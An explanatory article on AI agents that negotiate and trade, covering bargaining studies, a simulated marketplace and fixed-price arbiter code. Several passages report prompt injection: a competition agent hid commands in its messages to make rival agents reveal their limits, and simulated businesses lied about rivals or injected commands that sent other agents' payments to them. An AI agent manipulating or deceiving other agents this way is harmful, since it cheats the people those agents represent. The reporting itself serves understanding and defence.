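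In the chair sale, the agents could only divide a fixed gain. The lease and the job offer had several terms, so the two sides could also increase the total by trading concessions. Warm agents reached more deals of both kinds, and in the negotiations with several terms they earned more for themselves and created more joint value. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones and no longer created significantly more value. Dominant agents earned more from completed deals but created less joint value. Warmth therefore increased the total mainly by preventing failures, while dominance increased an agent's share at some cost to the total. (The comparison of completed deals may be a little unfair to warm agents, who may have closed difficult deals that colder agents lost.)

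The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages so that the other model would obey them. It got its opponents to reveal what they would accept and then pressed them for it. Its opponents rated the experience of negotiating with it in the bottom 4% of all agents. The agent with the best combined results reasoned step by step about both sides' interests before negotiating and protected its plans from prompt injection.

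Even that agent reached a deal in only 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition. Liang and Xu's agents nearly always agreed when they played copies of themselves. The tasks were different, and some of the competition's failed negotiations may have been sensible refusals. Still, agents with instructions from rival owners may fail to agree much more often than two copies of one model with matching prompts.

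In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the difference fell to about $1 after adjusting for this. Aggressive buyers, if anything, paid slightly more than others. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence for this is stronger for prices than for the chance of a sale. Aggressive instructions raised the estimated chance of selling an item by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for Opus, and neither effect is statistically significant.

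Both studies may be right. Anthropic's employees described a bargaining style in a short interview, while the competitors spent days refining their prompts against test opponents. Casual instructions may have little effect even if carefully refined prompts have a large one.

### Choosing among many sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents have to find each other before they can bargain. It has up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or contractors, asks them about prices and services, receives offers and pays for one. The experiments involve little haggling, but they separate total value from its division more clearly than Project Deal does.

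Each request is worth twice its average price to the customer if the business meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. For example, a meal that usually costs $10 is worth $20 to Alice if the restaurant has the outdoor seating she wants. If she pays $10, she and the restaurant each gain $10, ignoring the restaurant's costs. If she pays $8, she gains $12 and the restaurant gains $8, so the total is still $20. But if the restaurant has no outdoor seating, she loses whatever she paid and the restaurant gains the same amount, so the total is zero. An agent therefore adds value by finding a business that meets the requirements, while a lower price only moves value from the business to the customer.

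Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum gains for customers when the market showed each agent the three businesses that best matched the request. With an ordinary keyword search, agents did worse when the list of results was longer, and newer models were not necessarily better at handling the extra choice. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

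Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. An agent that pays the first acceptable seller gives up the advantage of being able to buy elsewhere, and sellers then gain more by answering quickly than by lowering their prices.

Some businesses in the simulation also cheated by inventing awards, falsely reporting food poisoning at rival restaurants, or using prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Prompt injection often got GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the cheating business.

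### Agents from different companies

All the agents in Project Deal were versions of Claude, and all those in the competition used the same OpenAI model. There is much less evidence about agents that different companies have built. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts in 2022. Clubic reports that by October 2026, personal agents in the United States were negotiating their users' bills with companies' customer service departments. OpenAI offers its agent, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, only on certain paid plans. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that such agents could help people who can't afford a negotiator, but could widen inequalities if wealthy people get the best ones first.

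Other plans are at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) suggests that buyers' and suppliers' agents "may eventually negotiate" invoice due dates and discounts for early payment. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) says that agents that can complete such transactions are not yet practical, partly because people don't trust them to agree on binding prices.

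Cognizant, a technology company, has built a demonstration in which ordinary code sets the price. A customer privately enters the most they will pay, and the seller's software submits the least it will accept. If a deal is possible, the code picks the price halfway between the seller's minimum and either the customer's maximum or the list price, whichever is lower. With a maximum of $1,000, a minimum of $910 and a list price of $1,050, the price is $955. Choosing the halfway price follows Nash's rule for two sides that value money in proportion to its amount. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (November 2026) presents a follow-up demonstration in which a customer's agent uses the same code to negotiate with a hotel's agent.

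The code prevents an agent from being talked into a bad price, but it doesn't stop owners from misstating their limits. If the customer enters $940 instead of $1,000, the price falls to $925. If the seller also enters $950 instead of $910, there is no deal, although both would have gained from one. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some such loss is unavoidable when only the owners know their true limits. Both sides must also agree in advance to the code and its rule, which is easier to arrange on one company's platform than between rivals.

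Anthropic is consulting law firms about norms for agents that negotiate, according to a Financial Times report summarised by NDTV Profit. It wants to know when an agent should check with its user and how far it should trust the other side's agent. One idea is a digitally signed document stating the user's instructions and the agent's rules, which would help the other side check what the agent has authority to agree to. But if the document also showed that the agent could never accept less than $60, it would work like the bet Schelling's house buyer used to bind himself.

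### When walking away is cheap

The agents in these experiments had no such means of binding themselves. In one Project Deal negotiation, a seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. Because they were bargaining over a price, they could simply meet in the middle. If they had failed to agree, the seller would have kept an old bike and the buyer would have kept their money.

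These conditions suit a study of how unequal capability affects prices, but they rule out the clashes between locked-in demands that worry DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo. Project Deal also doesn't provide a failure rate for ordinary haggling. Agents sold fewer than half of the 500 or more items on offer in the real market, but many of the others may have gone unsold because nobody would pay the least their owners would accept.

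Companies have since released stronger models than the ones in these three studies. These may compare offers more carefully and resist hidden commands, so those weaknesses may already be less common. The price advantage is likely to last longer, because it depends on the gap between the two agents, not on how good either one is. Even if everyone's agent improves, people who use cheaper models than others may keep getting worse terms.
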